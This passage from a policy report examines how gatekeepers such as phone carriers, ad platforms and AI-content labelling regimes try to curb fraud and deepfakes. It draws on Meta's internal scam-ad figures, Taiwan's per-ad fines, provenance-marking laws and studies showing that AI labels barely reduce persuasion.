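| Attest | Vouches for a fact in its own name | It vouched without good grounds | Finds a careless carrier |
| Verify | Compares the customer's answer with an independent record | It skipped the comparison | Forges the record or stays out of it |

A duty to attest lets the carrier choose its method. It can check every customer, or save money by guessing and risk having a bad call traced back to it. A duty to verify is easier to enforce before any harm occurs, because an inspector can ask for the carrier's records.

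Verification also needs a record that the customer does not control. A phone carrier has a good record of the numbers it has assigned, and an advertising platform can ask for identity papers. A radio station has no comparable record of hidden foreign agents, because the FARA database contains only what agents have declared. Congress required phone carriers to authenticate calls, but it has only ever required stations to ask questions of the people they deal with.

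### Have signatures reduced illegal calls?

The available figures show little recent progress in carriers' use of signatures. TNS, a company that analyses call traffic, reported that 85% of calls between the largest US carriers carried a signature in 2025, and that 93% of those had an A, according to BriefGlance's *Robocall Mitigation Gap Widens Between US Telecom Giants and Smaller Carriers*. A year earlier TNS had put the figures at 86% and 95%. Between smaller carriers, only 17.5% of calls carried a signature in 2025, which TNS attributed to those carriers modernising their networks more slowly.

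TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) draws on calls received by hundreds of carriers that use the company's software. It describes signed robocalls as "mostly level" across the three grades over six months. The figures include lawful robocalls, such as appointment reminders, and leave out unsigned calls, so they don't measure how many robocalls are illegal. They can't be used to tell whether there would have been more fraud without signatures, but they contain no evidence that fraud is now falling.

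Signatures help only if illegal calls are less likely than lawful ones to get an A. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of all calls are illegal and that 90% of lawful calls get an A. If only 20% of illegal calls get one, about 2% of calls with an A are illegal, compared with 47% of calls without one. A receiving carrier could then treat a missing A as a serious warning. If careless carriers give an A to 80% of illegal calls, about 9% of calls with an A are illegal, barely below the 10% for all calls.

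TNS warned in February 2026 that an A-level attestation had become a less reliable sign of a legitimate call. It gave the example of the SIM box, a device that holds many SIM cards and feeds calls into a mobile network as if ordinary subscribers had dialled them. The mobile carrier sees one of its own numbers and may give the call an A.

A fraudster can also get an A legitimately. Anyone who rents a number from a carrier under a real name has the right to use it, and the grade does not cover what the caller says or whose voice a recording imitates. Kramer could have rented a New Hampshire number and played the same recording, and his carrier could have signed the calls correctly. Voters would not have seen Sullivan's number, but they would still have heard the imitation of Biden's voice. The signature would have helped mainly afterwards, by identifying the originating carrier, which would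 have had Kramer's name on file.

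## Does verifying advertisers reduce deceptive ads?

Advertising platforms can check advertisers' identity documents and reject anyone who has none. Deceptive ads have declined where governments have required this. In Taiwan, the best-documented case, estimates of the decline range from no more than 29% to as much as 96%, and some of the ads moved to other countries.

### How an ad gets onto a screen

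A customer can buy most ads on Facebook or Instagram with only a user account, which takes a name, a birthdate, and an email address or phone number. The customer uploads the ad, chooses the countries and audience, and sets a budget. Software reviews the ad, often within minutes. Each time the platform has an ad space to fill on a user's screen, it runs an instant auction among the ads aimed at people like that user. It weighs each bid by how likely the user is to respond, so an ad that is more likely to get a response can beat one with a higher bid.

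To verify an advertiser before the ad auction, the platform asks for a legal name and address, and for a government identity document or proof that a company exists. It may also ask who is paying and on whose behalf. According to PPC Land (2026), an advertising trade site, Meta has required verification from selected advertisers in Thailand since October 2025 and publishes their answers in its Ad Library, a searchable public database of ads. A licence check goes further by establishing, for example, whether a financial regulator has authorised the firm to sell investments.

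Checking advertisers' identities makes a ban harder to escape, because a fraudster needs more than a new email address to sign up again. It also gives the police a name. But it doesn't show whether an ad's claims are true, whether a celebrity such as Gisele Bündchen agreed to appear in it, or whether the verified person is acting for someone else.

Fraudsters can also evade verification. Much of the evidence comes from internal Meta documents that Reuters described in late 2025. Meta had hired a consultancy, Propellerfish, to find out why its Chinese business produced so many banned ads. The consultants found that advertisers used stolen accounts and made fake documents with AI tools in case Meta tried to verify them.

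Intermediaries make verification less effective. Meta sells most of its Chinese ads through 11 large agencies, which share their accounts with smaller agencies. Meta may therefore check an agency without learning who bought the ad. In 2024, the smaller agencies it had newly verified were bringing in ads at a rate of $240 million a year, and Meta found that half of that advertising broke its rules.

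Jeff Horwitz, one of the Reuters reporters, tested this by renting accounts from such agencies for $30 or less each. He gave his real name and said he wanted to run banned ads. His ads, which offered a 10% weekly return, reached more than 20,000 people. Meta then deleted its directory of partner agencies and said it was reviewing the programme.

### How many advertisers do Google and Meta check?

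Google announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify all its advertisers. PPC Land, citing Google's 2024 safety report, reported that by the end of that year more than 90% of the ads people saw on Google came from verified advertisers. In Australia the figure reached 98% in 2025, according to Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before Australians ever see them*.

Meta instead reports the share of its ad revenue that comes from verified advertisers, which was 55% in 2024 and 70% in 2025. In March 2026 it set a target of 90% by the end of the year. The rest would come from low-risk businesses such as family shops, according to EMARKETER's *Meta expands advertiser verification amid scam concerns*. The two companies' figures are not directly comparable. Large brands spend far more than small ones, so Meta could verify the advertisers behind most of its revenue and still leave most of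 its advertisers unchecked.

Google's wider checks may be one reason fraudsters seem to prefer Meta. In April 2025 Meta staff reviewed fraudsters' online forums and concluded that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta than on Google. The staff did not give reasons, and the companies differ in other ways. For example, many people see Google's ads while searching for something specific. Google also still needs to screen ads despite verifying advertisers. Its *2025 Ads Safety Report* counts 602 million ads removed and 4 million accounts suspended for violations linked to scams.

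### What Meta estimated about its own ads

In late 2024 Meta's staff projected that 10.1% of that year's revenue, about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams, illegal gambling and banned goods. They also estimated that Meta's platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud, and that these brought in about $7 billion a year.

Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the first figure "rough and overly-inclusive" because it included many legitimate ads. Rima Amin, a Meta manager, told a London conference in early 2026 that "real scams" might have made up 3–4% of 2024 revenue, according to The Media Leader's *Meta admits revenue from fraud and scam ads* (2026). That is $5 billion to $7 billion, close to the internal estimate for high-risk scam ads. The dispute is mostly about the other $9 billion or so, which includes ads for gambling and banned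 goods as well as ads that only looked suspicious.

Meta banned advertisers only when its software was at least 95% certain they were committing fraud. That rule implies that wrongly banning one honest advertiser is as bad as letting 19 fraudulent ones stay. Human reviewers could have settled many of the cases below 95%, but Meta mostly charged likely fraudsters more instead, which was cheaper.

Staff called these higher prices "penalty bids". They were meant to make suspects lose more auctions, and whether they did depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose an honest advertiser bids $20 for a thousand views and a suspected fraudster bids $50, in an auction where the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up.

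| How the platform counts the suspect's $50 bid | Winner | Platform receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In full | Suspect | $20 |
| At half its value | Suspect | $40 |
| At a third of its value | Honest advertiser | $16.67 |

The mild penalty doubles the platform's income from that ad space and protects nobody, while the heavier one prevents the scam ad from being shown and slightly reduces the platform's income. The Consumer Federation of America (2026), which sued Meta in April, argues that Meta makes more money from riskier advertisers. Stone replied that in tests the policy reduced scam reports and slightly reduced overall revenue. If so, the penalties were large enough to keep out some fraudulent ads, though Meta still collected more from the suspected advertisers who kept winning auctions.

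A small advertiser could keep its account until Meta had flagged it at least eight times for financial fraud, and some big spenders collected more than 500 strikes without losing theirs. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not supposed to take steps that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Stone said this was a projection, not a hard limit.

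Meta's Chinese business offers a rough before-and-after test of stricter enforcement. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut the share of Chinese ad revenue that came from scams and other banned ads from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said that Meta had always meant the team to be temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had not ordered it to be disbanded. The fall and rebound suggest that the main limit on enforcement at the time was Meta's effort.

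### Would it pay Meta to verify everyone?

Meta's internal figures allow a rough test of the screening condition, under which checking advertisers is profitable only if the expected penalty exceeds the lost revenue plus the cost of the checks.

Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion over scam ads. High-risk scam ads earned about $7 billion a year, so even if the fines were certain, they would be less than the revenue. In November 2024, Meta staff wrote that six months' income from the legally riskiest scam ads almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement".

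Verifying every advertiser worldwide looked even worse. Meta staff estimated that the checks would cost about $2 billion and could reduce revenue by up to 4.8%, according to a Reuters report on Meta's dealings with regulators, also published in the insurance trade magazine Carrier Management. On 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, 4.8% is $7.9 billion. For verification to make financial sense, the expected penalty would have to approach $10 billion, about ten times what Meta anticipated.

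These calculations are rough. The fines and the revenue may not cover the same period, 4.8% is the top of the range, and checking should cost less once existing advertisers have been verified. The condition also leaves out damage to a platform's reputation. But halving the costs would still not close the gap.

Stone denied that Meta acts only when forced. The company planned to reduce the disputed 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027, and it says user reports of scam ads have fallen by more than half. But Meta considered announcing universal verification during 2025 and then dropped the idea. It set its 90% target four months after Reuters published the first documents, when it already faced a lawsuit over them, so bad publicity may have prompted the target when the expected fines had not.

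### Taiwan's price per ad

Governments have taken very different approaches to the same platforms.

| Place | Whom platforms verify | What backs it up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taiwan | All advertisers | A threatened fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad |
| Singapore | All advertisers | A legal mandate |
| Japan | No general requirement | Meta's voluntary removal of scam ads |
| Britain | Financial advertisers | Meta's voluntary promise, with no fines for paid ads before 2027 |
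| Australia | Financial advertisers | Fines of up to A$50 million ($35 million) |

A 2023 law in Taiwan required platforms to verify advertisers of financial products. Regulators gave Meta the extra time it asked for but were unhappy with what followed. In 2024 they extended the duty to all advertisers and told Meta how much it would be fined for each unverified scam ad.

A fine per ad grows with the number of ads, so it can exceed the revenue they bring in. Meta's staff estimated that ads that broke its rules on false advertising or banned products earned about $342 million a year in Taiwan, or 18% of its sales there. At $180,000 each, fines on 1,900 ads would equal that revenue. Staff concluded that the fines would exceed Meta's profit in Taiwan and that it would be cheaper to leave than to disobey. Meta rushed to verify its advertisers before the deadline. Taiwan fined it only about $590,000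 in 2025, for four violations, so most of the effect must have come from the threat of fines.

Taiwan's digital ministry told Reuters that stricter rules had cut investment scam ads by 96% and impersonation scam ads by 94%. Meta's tests in Taiwan and Singapore found that verification immediately reduced scam ads by up to 29%.

Both sets of figures may be right, because they measure different things. The ministry's figures cover the two kinds of scam it had pursued hardest, over about a year, while Meta counted scam ads generally and looked at the immediate effect. The ministry's figures also reflect more than verification, because over the same period Taiwan built an AI system to scan Meta's ads, opened a portal where citizens could report fraud, and set up partnerships with companies to detect it.

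Meta's analysis of Taiwan gives another reason to doubt that identity checks alone could produce a 96% fall. Unverified advertisers there produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones. If that refers to the volume of ads, blocking every unverified advertiser would have cut problematic advertising by about 67%, and the actual fall would have been smaller because some would have passed the check and carried on. A 29% fall is therefore believable for verification alone, but a much larger one would need the scanning and reporting too, unless investment scams came almost entirely from people who could not produce any documents.

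Singapore has concluded that checking advertisers' identities is not enough. Its police reported in early 2024 that fraudsters had reached more than 90% of social media scam victims through Facebook or Instagram. The government told Reuters it would broaden its verification rules, including those that require facial recognition to stop people impersonating public figures. Facial recognition targets ads that mislead people about who is speaking, a problem that checking the ad buyer's passport does not address.

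### Ads that move abroad

Meta's staff also found that many of the ads blocked in Taiwan ran in other countries instead. Fraudsters often select several countries for a single campaign, and when the auction software cannot spend the budget in Taiwan, it spends the money in the remaining countries. If a campaign had split $1,000 evenly among five countries, for instance, the other four would now get $250 each instead of $200, and the total number of people who saw the scam might hardly change.

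Kraakman described a different kind of displacement, in which a wrongdoer refused by one gatekeeper looks for another. Here the gatekeeper's own software moves the campaign without the fraudster having to do anything. Meta therefore also recovered much of the revenue it would have lost. Staff wrote in March 2025 that the money had been "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries" and that the harm would be too.

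A platform could prevent this rerouting by refusing to run a campaign anywhere once the advertiser fails a check in one country. Regulators could also ask for worldwide figures, since a national count will overstate the benefit of verification. Rerouting probably has limits, because an ad in which a Taiwanese celebrity recommends shares in Mandarin is of little use in Brazil. However, AI tools make it cheaper to produce a local version.

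An advertiser verification rule that pushes fraudulent ads into other countries may eventually spread to those countries. Meta staff warned in a briefing for Zuckerberg that if one country's crackdown worsened fraud elsewhere, regulators in those places would probably crack down too.

### Japan's voluntary route

In 2024 Japanese regulators were angry about a flood of scam ads on Facebook and Instagram, including fake celebrity endorsements made with AI. Meta feared that regulators would make advertiser verification compulsory. Its staff found out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan were using to find scam ads in Meta's Ad Library, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent.

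Within a few months the searches found fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none in the last four days of the effort. A prominent legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not impose the rule. Meta's staff wrote that the aim was to make the ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Meta then did the same in other countries as part of what it called its global playbook. In the playbook, Meta advised staff to offer regulators a voluntary scheme a year before an expected law, ask for time to let it work, and extend the scheme to "new and risky" advertisers after six months.

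Stone said there was nothing misleading about this, because every ad deleted from the library also disappeared from the platform. That is a fair defence of the deletions, but staff deleted the ads regulators were most likely to find, so the searches no longer reliably showed what ordinary users saw. Taiwan's scanning system should be harder to game than a keyword search, but if it draws on the Ad Library, the ministry's figures could also make the problem look smaller than it is.

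### Checks that cover only some ads

Verifying only advertisers in risky categories is cheaper than verifying all of them and inconveniences fewer honest businesses. But the platform then has to work out which ads belong in those categories, and fraudsters have an incentive to miscategorize theirs.

Facebook's first large identity check, for political ads, ran into this problem. During the 2016 US election, Russian buyers had posed as American activists, and some had paid in roubles. From 2018 Facebook required political advertisers to show an identity document and confirm a US address. Advertisers had to declare which ads were political, and Facebook tried to catch undeclared ones.

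*An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (Le Pochat et al., 2022) checked 33.8 million ads from around the 2020 US election. Facebook made the wrong decision on 83% of the undeclared ads it had to judge. Worldwide, it missed 61% more political ads than it flagged, and 55% of the ads it flagged in the United States were not political. Most political advertisers did declare their ads, so the check gave voters useful information about advertisers willing to follow the rule, but it did much less about those who were not. Meta and Google have since stopped selling political ads in the EU.

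Britain relies on a similar declaration for financial ads. In 2022, Meta promised to let only firms authorised by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the financial regulator, advertise financial services there. Reuters' *Meta vowed to stop illegal financial ads in Britain* (2026) reported that the FCA counted 1,052 illegal ads for currency trading and certain complex investments on Meta's platforms in one week of November 2025. Of these, 56% came from advertisers the FCA had already reported to Meta. Stopping an advertiser the regulator has already named does not take a sophisticated check, so many of these ads probably ran because Meta had too little reason to act.

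Meta said it acts on the vast majority of reports within days. The FCA cannot penalise Meta for the ads. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine platforms up to 10% of global revenue for illegal user posts. But its power over paid scam ads will not begin until at least 2027, a delay Ofcom blames partly on a legal challenge. A government fraud strategy published in March 2026 would shift more responsibility onto technology companies, but critics told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that it contained no substantial obligations.

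A Reuters reporter compared the two systems by trying to run a Facebook ad teasing returns of 10% a week in both Britain and Australia. Meta asked whether the ad was for financial services, and both times the reporter left the box unticked, as a fraudster would. The ad ran in Britain. In Australia, where Meta faces large fines if it fails to detect scams, Meta blocked the ad and asked for proof of authorisation from the financial regulator.

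One ad in each country is a tiny sample, and ad review can be erratic. Still, the advertiser gave the same false answer in both countries, and Meta overrode it only where a mistake could be expensive. Meta attributed the result to unspecified improvements in its Australian process and said it was looking for safeguards that worked globally. The test makes it hard to argue that Meta lacked the technology to recognise the ad.

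### Google's pharmacy ban

The best study of a licence check concerns search ads for pharmacies. From February 2010 Google refused ads in the United States from online pharmacies that the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy had not certified. Google had reason to act because the Justice Department was investigating it for selling ads to Canadian pharmacies that illegally shipped drugs to Americans. In 2011 Google forfeited $500 million to settle the case, a sum based on its revenue from the ads plus the pharmacies' revenue from American customers.

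Chesnes, Dai and Jin (2017), in *Banning Foreign Pharmacies from Sponsored Search*, used click data to see where people went after the ban. Pharmacies without the association's certificate received fewer clicks overall. Those certified by another body lost their paid clicks but recovered some of that traffic through Google's ordinary search results. Pharmacies with no certificate lost traffic from both paid and ordinary results.

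The ban therefore worked best against the least trustworthy sellers, and the displacement was only partial. The researchers suggested that it made the middle group harder to find, and that it may also have made shoppers more worried about the safety and legality of the uncertified group. Some customers also lost an easy route to pharmacies that another certifier considered sound. The study measured clicks, not harm, and pharmacies suit a licence check unusually well because a trusted body already keeps a list of them, while no such list exists for anti-wrinkle creams.

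### American bills and lawsuits

In February 2026 two US senators, Ruben Gallego and Bernie Moreno, introduced a bill that would make identity checks a national duty. Under the U.S. Senate's *Safeguarding Consumers from Advertising Misconduct Act* (2026), known as the SCAM Act, a platform would break the law if it took money for a fraudulent ad and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Those steps would include:

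- verifying every advertiser's legal name, location and identity papers before an ad runs;
- taking reasonable measures against false, stolen or synthetic identities;
- running a programme to detect impersonation;
- investigating a reported ad within 72 hours, and removing it within another 24 if it breaks the law.

Under the bill, a platform that followed an FTC-approved programme would be presumed to have complied. That would give it a reason to look for fraud without fearing liability for each failure. The FTC, state attorneys general and injured people could all sue, and a court could triple the damages for deliberate violations. The bill would also set aside part of Section 230, the law that shields online services from liability for other people's content.

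The bill's definitions are narrower than its aims. It covers services that are mainly forums for user-generated content, which includes Facebook but probably excludes search engines and networks that place ads on other companies' sites. It also covers only ads that are commercial and likely to cause financial harm, so it would not apply to a political ad with a hidden sponsor. Campaigners are promoting a model state law, the SAFE Platforms Act, which would require platforms to verify advertisers before running their ads, according to Newsroom America's *Check My Ads Launches Campaign Pressing Platforms to Curb Online Scams* (2026).

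Other officials have turned to existing consumer law. On 22 October 2026, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scam ads (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). California's Santa Clara County had filed a similar suit in May. One ad in Rhode Island's complaint claimed to undo Alzheimer's within 45 days, and Meta's Ad Library held over 2,000 variants of it. The state wants penalties, refunds for consumers, Meta's profits from the ads and a court-appointed monitor. In September, Meta asked a court to throw out a suit over scam ads, arguing that its terms of service do not promise the "impossible task" of shielding users from all misleading content (MediaPost, 2026, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*).

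Rhode Island also alleges that Meta's AI tools helped fraudsters make their ads. Horwitz's experiment shows how that can happen. His text only asked whether viewers wanted a 10% weekly return. Meta's software offered ten variants with AI-generated people and new wording, and one promised "a steady weekly income with our proven system". He refused them because they made false claims. If an advertiser accepted, the platform would have partly written the deception, which would make it much harder to draw the usual distinction between the author of a message and the business that carries it.

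### Making platforms pay for losses

Some lawmakers want platforms to cover part of scam victims' losses. An internal Meta analysis calculated that rules in Europe and Britain making the company liable for its users' scam losses could cost it up to $9.3 billion. That is nearly as much as it would cost to verify every advertiser in the world, and far more than it would cost to verify those who advertise in Europe.

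The EU is close to adopting a weaker version. Its governments approved a new Payment Services Regulation on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). A European Parliament committee backed it on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December. If it passes, a bank will have to refund, within 15 business days, a customer whom a fraudster tricked by posing as the bank (The Portugal Brief, 2026, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*). Refunds are subject to conditions, including that the customer has told the police and the bank.

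The European Parliament's *Payment services deal* explains that a bank that has paid can recover the money from an online platform that knew of the fraudulent content and failed to remove it. The deal will also require firms that advertise financial services to show the largest platforms that they hold a licence.

The bank's claim against the platform may matter more than the refund. Most victims of the Bündchen ads lost too little to bother reporting it, and few people would sue Meta over 45 reais. A bank can combine thousands of losses, has records of them and can afford lawyers. Banks in Europe already have to refund many victims before disputing who is liable. In October 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Payment services* (2026) that a bank must immediately refund a payment the customer never authorised, even if it thinks the customer was grossly negligent. The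 case involved a Polish woman who lost about €700 after typing her login details into a copy of her bank's website.

The new rule has two large gaps. Its refund for people tricked into approving a payment covers only fraud by someone posing as their bank, so a person who paid a fake shop after seeing a celebrity deepfake would have no claim to it. And a platform is liable only for content that someone has reported to it. That should make platforms remove reported ads faster, and would have exposed them to claims for ignoring reports like the FCA's. But a platform would not be liable for the ads of a fraudster who replaces each one before anyone complains.

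## Do labels get applied, and do they change what people believe?

Identity checks help a platform find out who bought an ad, but the people who watched the Bündchen video needed to know that the woman on screen was a computer-generated copy. Laws in the EU, China, California and India now require AI companies to mark what their systems produce, and some also require platforms to show viewers a label. In September 2026 four large platforms labelled 61% of the AI-made files that researchers uploaded without disguise, but the same researchers found labels on only a third of the deepfakes already circulating on sensitive topics. Experiments suggest that a label makes people more doubtful of a message but often has little effect on how much the message changes their opinions.

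### How a file carries a record of its origin

Provenance marking means attaching data or a watermark to a file to record how it was made, including whether AI was involved. The best-known system is Content Credentials, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Google, Meta, OpenAI and TikTok. When an AI tool using the standard produces an image, it writes a short record of its name and the date, computes a digital fingerprint of the image, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature, and the check fails if someone has altered the image or the record.

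Signed metadata is hard to forge but easy to delete. Il Sole 24 Ore points out that a screenshot, a screen recording or a change of file format produces a new file without the metadata. Platforms also often discard or corrupt it when they compress uploads.

An invisible watermark is a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels or sound, so it can survive compression that destroys metadata. Heavy editing or a deliberate attack can still remove it, and only software that knows the pattern can find it. Google's watermark, SynthID, for example, needs Google's detector. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, looked for detectors from 13 AI companies. It found six and fooled five of them.

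A visible label, such as a logo in the corner or a caption, needs no software to read. But an uploader can crop it out, and viewers may miss it or not know what it means.

All these marks depend on the AI tool adding them. Someone who runs an open-weight model can usually switch the marking off, so a missing mark is not evidence that a person made the file.

A label also reaches the viewer only if several companies each do their part. The AI tool must mark the file, the mark must survive until the upload, and the platform must read it and show the label where people will look. If each of these four steps worked for 80% of the files that reached it (an invented figure), people would see a label on only 41% of AI-made files. Analysts at RAND, a US think tank, argued in June 2026 that it is unrealistic to expect every step to work, according to Make Influence's *Content Credentials (C2PA)*.

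### What the laws require

| Place | Makers of AI tools | Platforms | In force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU | Put hidden marks in images, audio, video and text, and provide a way to detect them | No firm duty to label, but the largest must reduce "systemic risks", and labels are one suggested method | 2 August 2026; for tools already on the market, hidden marks from 2 December 2026 |
| California | Put hidden marks in images, audio and video, and provide a free checking tool | Detect the marks and show users what they contain | Tools: 2 August 2026, revised 30 September; platforms: 1 January 2027 |
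| China | Add visible labels and hidden marks | Look for the marks in uploads and add a notice | 1 September 2025 |
| India | Add visible labels and, where feasible, permanent hidden marks | Ask uploaders, check their answers and label | 20 February 2026 |

Besides the duty on toolmakers, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires businesses that use AI to tell the audience when they publish a deepfake. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

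Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* describes a voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, with one section on marking and another on labelling. Signing the code makes it easier for companies to prove that they comply. Companies that don't sign have to justify their own methods and can expect more questions from regulators.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give an example close to the Bündchen case: a company outside the EU that uses AI to put a celebrity's likeness in an ad shown in the EU must label it. That duty is useful against an ordinary advertiser that cuts corners, but a gang already committing fraud will ignore it. People who post deepfakes for purely personal reasons have no duty to label them.

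The AI Act does not make platforms and broadcasters that merely carry other people's content liable if they fail to preserve the marks, though the Commission "strongly encouraged" them to do so. The Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to limit harm to elections, public health and the like, and it lists prominent labels on deepfakes among the measures they might take. The EU has therefore put firmer duties on the makers of AI tools and on publishers than on platforms, which could most easily show the label.

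Article 50 also requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI unless that is obvious. Under the Commission's non-binding reading, an AI agent that contacts people must also disclose whom it is acting for. If companies follow that reading, the disclosure would address deception about who is speaking more directly than a label that says only "AI-generated".

California now relies more on platforms. An amendment that took effect on 30 September 2026 dropped the AI Transparency Act's requirement that toolmakers offer users a visible label. It also removed the threshold of one million monthly users, so the law now covers any generative AI system that the California public can use, with a few exemptions. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the hidden mark must record the provider's name, the system and its version, the time and date, and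 a unique identifier.

From January 2027, platforms will have to make those marks visible to users. The National Law Review reports that the rule applies to social networks, file-sharing and mass-messaging services, and search engines with more than two million monthly users. Websites that offer AI systems for download will also be barred from knowingly offering any that don't add the hidden marks. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) puts the penalty at $5,000 per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation.

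The download rule could keep some open-weight models off the best-known sites, though a user can still alter a model after downloading it. In California, a provider that knows a licensee has disabled the marks has 72 hours to cut the licensee off or send a notice. The licensee then has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using it. If it does neither, the provider must report it to the state's attorney general. But the provider has no duty to look for such changes, and will rarely have to act if it doesn't.

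China's rules are the most specific about platforms. A platform must check each upload for the hidden mark and, if it finds one, tell viewers that the content is AI-made. If there is no mark, the platform must label the content as possibly AI-made when the uploader declares that AI was involved, and as suspected AI-made when the platform only detects traces of AI. These three labels let viewers see how good the platform's evidence is, much like the A, B and C grades that American phone carriers give to calls.

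India's rules require large social networks to have uploaders declare whether their content is AI-generated and to check those declarations with technical tools. How much the check adds depends on whether the tools can detect AI content without embedded marks, because an uploader who lies has probably removed the marks too.

### How often platforms apply the labels

Journalists ran the first tests. In 2025 the Washington Post uploaded one AI-made video to eight platforms, and only YouTube disclosed its origin, in a notice that was easy to miss, according to *Platform Transparency Falters*. *Tech platforms fail to label AI content* describes a later test by Indicator of 516 posts on five platforms, which repeatedly failed to label them. Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, and *AI labeling is still very much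 a work in progress* reports that every platform except Instagram had improved.

The most recent test used more AI tools and fewer files. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, asked ten popular AI tools for a realistic image and video of a person walking down the street. On 21 September they uploaded the resulting 17 files to four platforms, with only the videos going to YouTube. After 24 hours, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads.

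| Share of AI-made uploads labelled | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |

Platforms have probably improved since March, but the two columns are not directly comparable. The teams used different tools and may have counted labels differently when a platform put them only in a post's description. With only 17 files, one or two results also change a percentage a lot.

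The September failures are hard to excuse, because 15 of the 17 files carried a hidden signal that free tools could read. All four platforms labelled every file they received from Google's Gemini. TikTok and YouTube did not label the OpenAI files, which had both signed metadata and a watermark. X did not label the files from Meta AI or the video editor CapCut.

Part of the problem is that companies check for different marks. The images that Meta's AI produced in the March test carried a standard metadata tag, which Instagram read but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, according to *AI disclosure on social media* by IPTC, the standards body that maintains the tag. This problem is unusually easy to fix, and a rule naming the formats each platform must read would probably fix much of it.

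Platforms also discard most of the marks. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own posts, most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could detect. An AI-made video saved from one platform and posted on another may therefore have no mark for the second platform to detect. According to a California Legislature analysis, a state bill, AB 2713, proposed to forbid large platforms from stripping such data from files that users download.

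These uploads show how platforms treat people who aren't hiding anything. To study deceptive material, the researchers also collected 10,722 recent posts in late August 2026, using search terms for sensitive topics, such as "war", "flood" and "trump", and explicit AI terms such as "deepfake". They classified a random 500 by hand. Among the 400 posts from the sensitive searches, they found 43 deepfakes, of which the platform's own system had labeled only 14 (33%). The deepfakes in the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views. Some were invented war footage, and others were short fake segments inside longer compilation videos.

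With only 43 cases, the margin of error runs from roughly 20% to 48%. The coders counted a post as AI-made only if they could see clear signs, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts they had judged unclear or genuine did have AI labels. The true share of AI-made posts with labels could therefore be higher or lower than a third, but it would have to be far above the margin for labels to be a reliable warning.

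People who want to deceive may remove the marks, which could explain the gap between 61% and 33%, though the researchers could not test this. Many labels also depend on the uploader's honesty. Creators applied about 40% of the labels on Instagram and TikTok, and several studies have found that labelled posts attract less engagement, so creators have a reason not to label their posts.

Even when a platform applies a label, viewers may not see it. On Instagram, 40% of the labels in the full collection appeared only in the post's description, which takes one or two clicks to open. On YouTube the figure was 18%.

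### How persuasive are AI-written messages?

Labels can only reduce persuasion if AI-written messages change opinions in the first place. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write arguments for four policies that few Americans had strong views on, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Participants rated their support for one of the policies from 0 to 100 before and after reading the argument for it. Support rose by 9.74 points on average. The study had no control group that read an unrelated text, so some of the rise may come from participants guessing what the researchers wanted.

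Conversations with a chatbot can persuade people too. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, across 707 political issues. Models became up to 51% more persuasive when trained specifically to persuade, and up to 27% more persuasive when instructed in how to argue. The most effective approach was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

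These results suggest that an AI label is likely to have little effect when a message persuades readers with a lot of apparent evidence. Knowing who or what wrote the message doesn't give them a reason to think the evidence is wrong.

### What happens when readers know that AI wrote it

Gallegos and colleagues tested this by varying only the stated author of a text. The analysis covered 1,601 American adults recruited online in July 2024. Some were told that an "expert AI model" had written the text, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. In the AI-label group, 94.6% believed the label, as did 89.3% of the human-label group.

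The AI label made almost no difference. Support rose by 0.11 points more in the group with the label than in the group without one, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. The label could therefore have reduced the message's effect by about 1.7 points at most, which is less than a fifth of that effect. The labels also didn't significantly change how accurate people found the text or whether they would share it. Compared with the human label, the AI label lowered persuasion by about a point, which could easily be chance, but among older participants it lowered persuasion by about 3 points.

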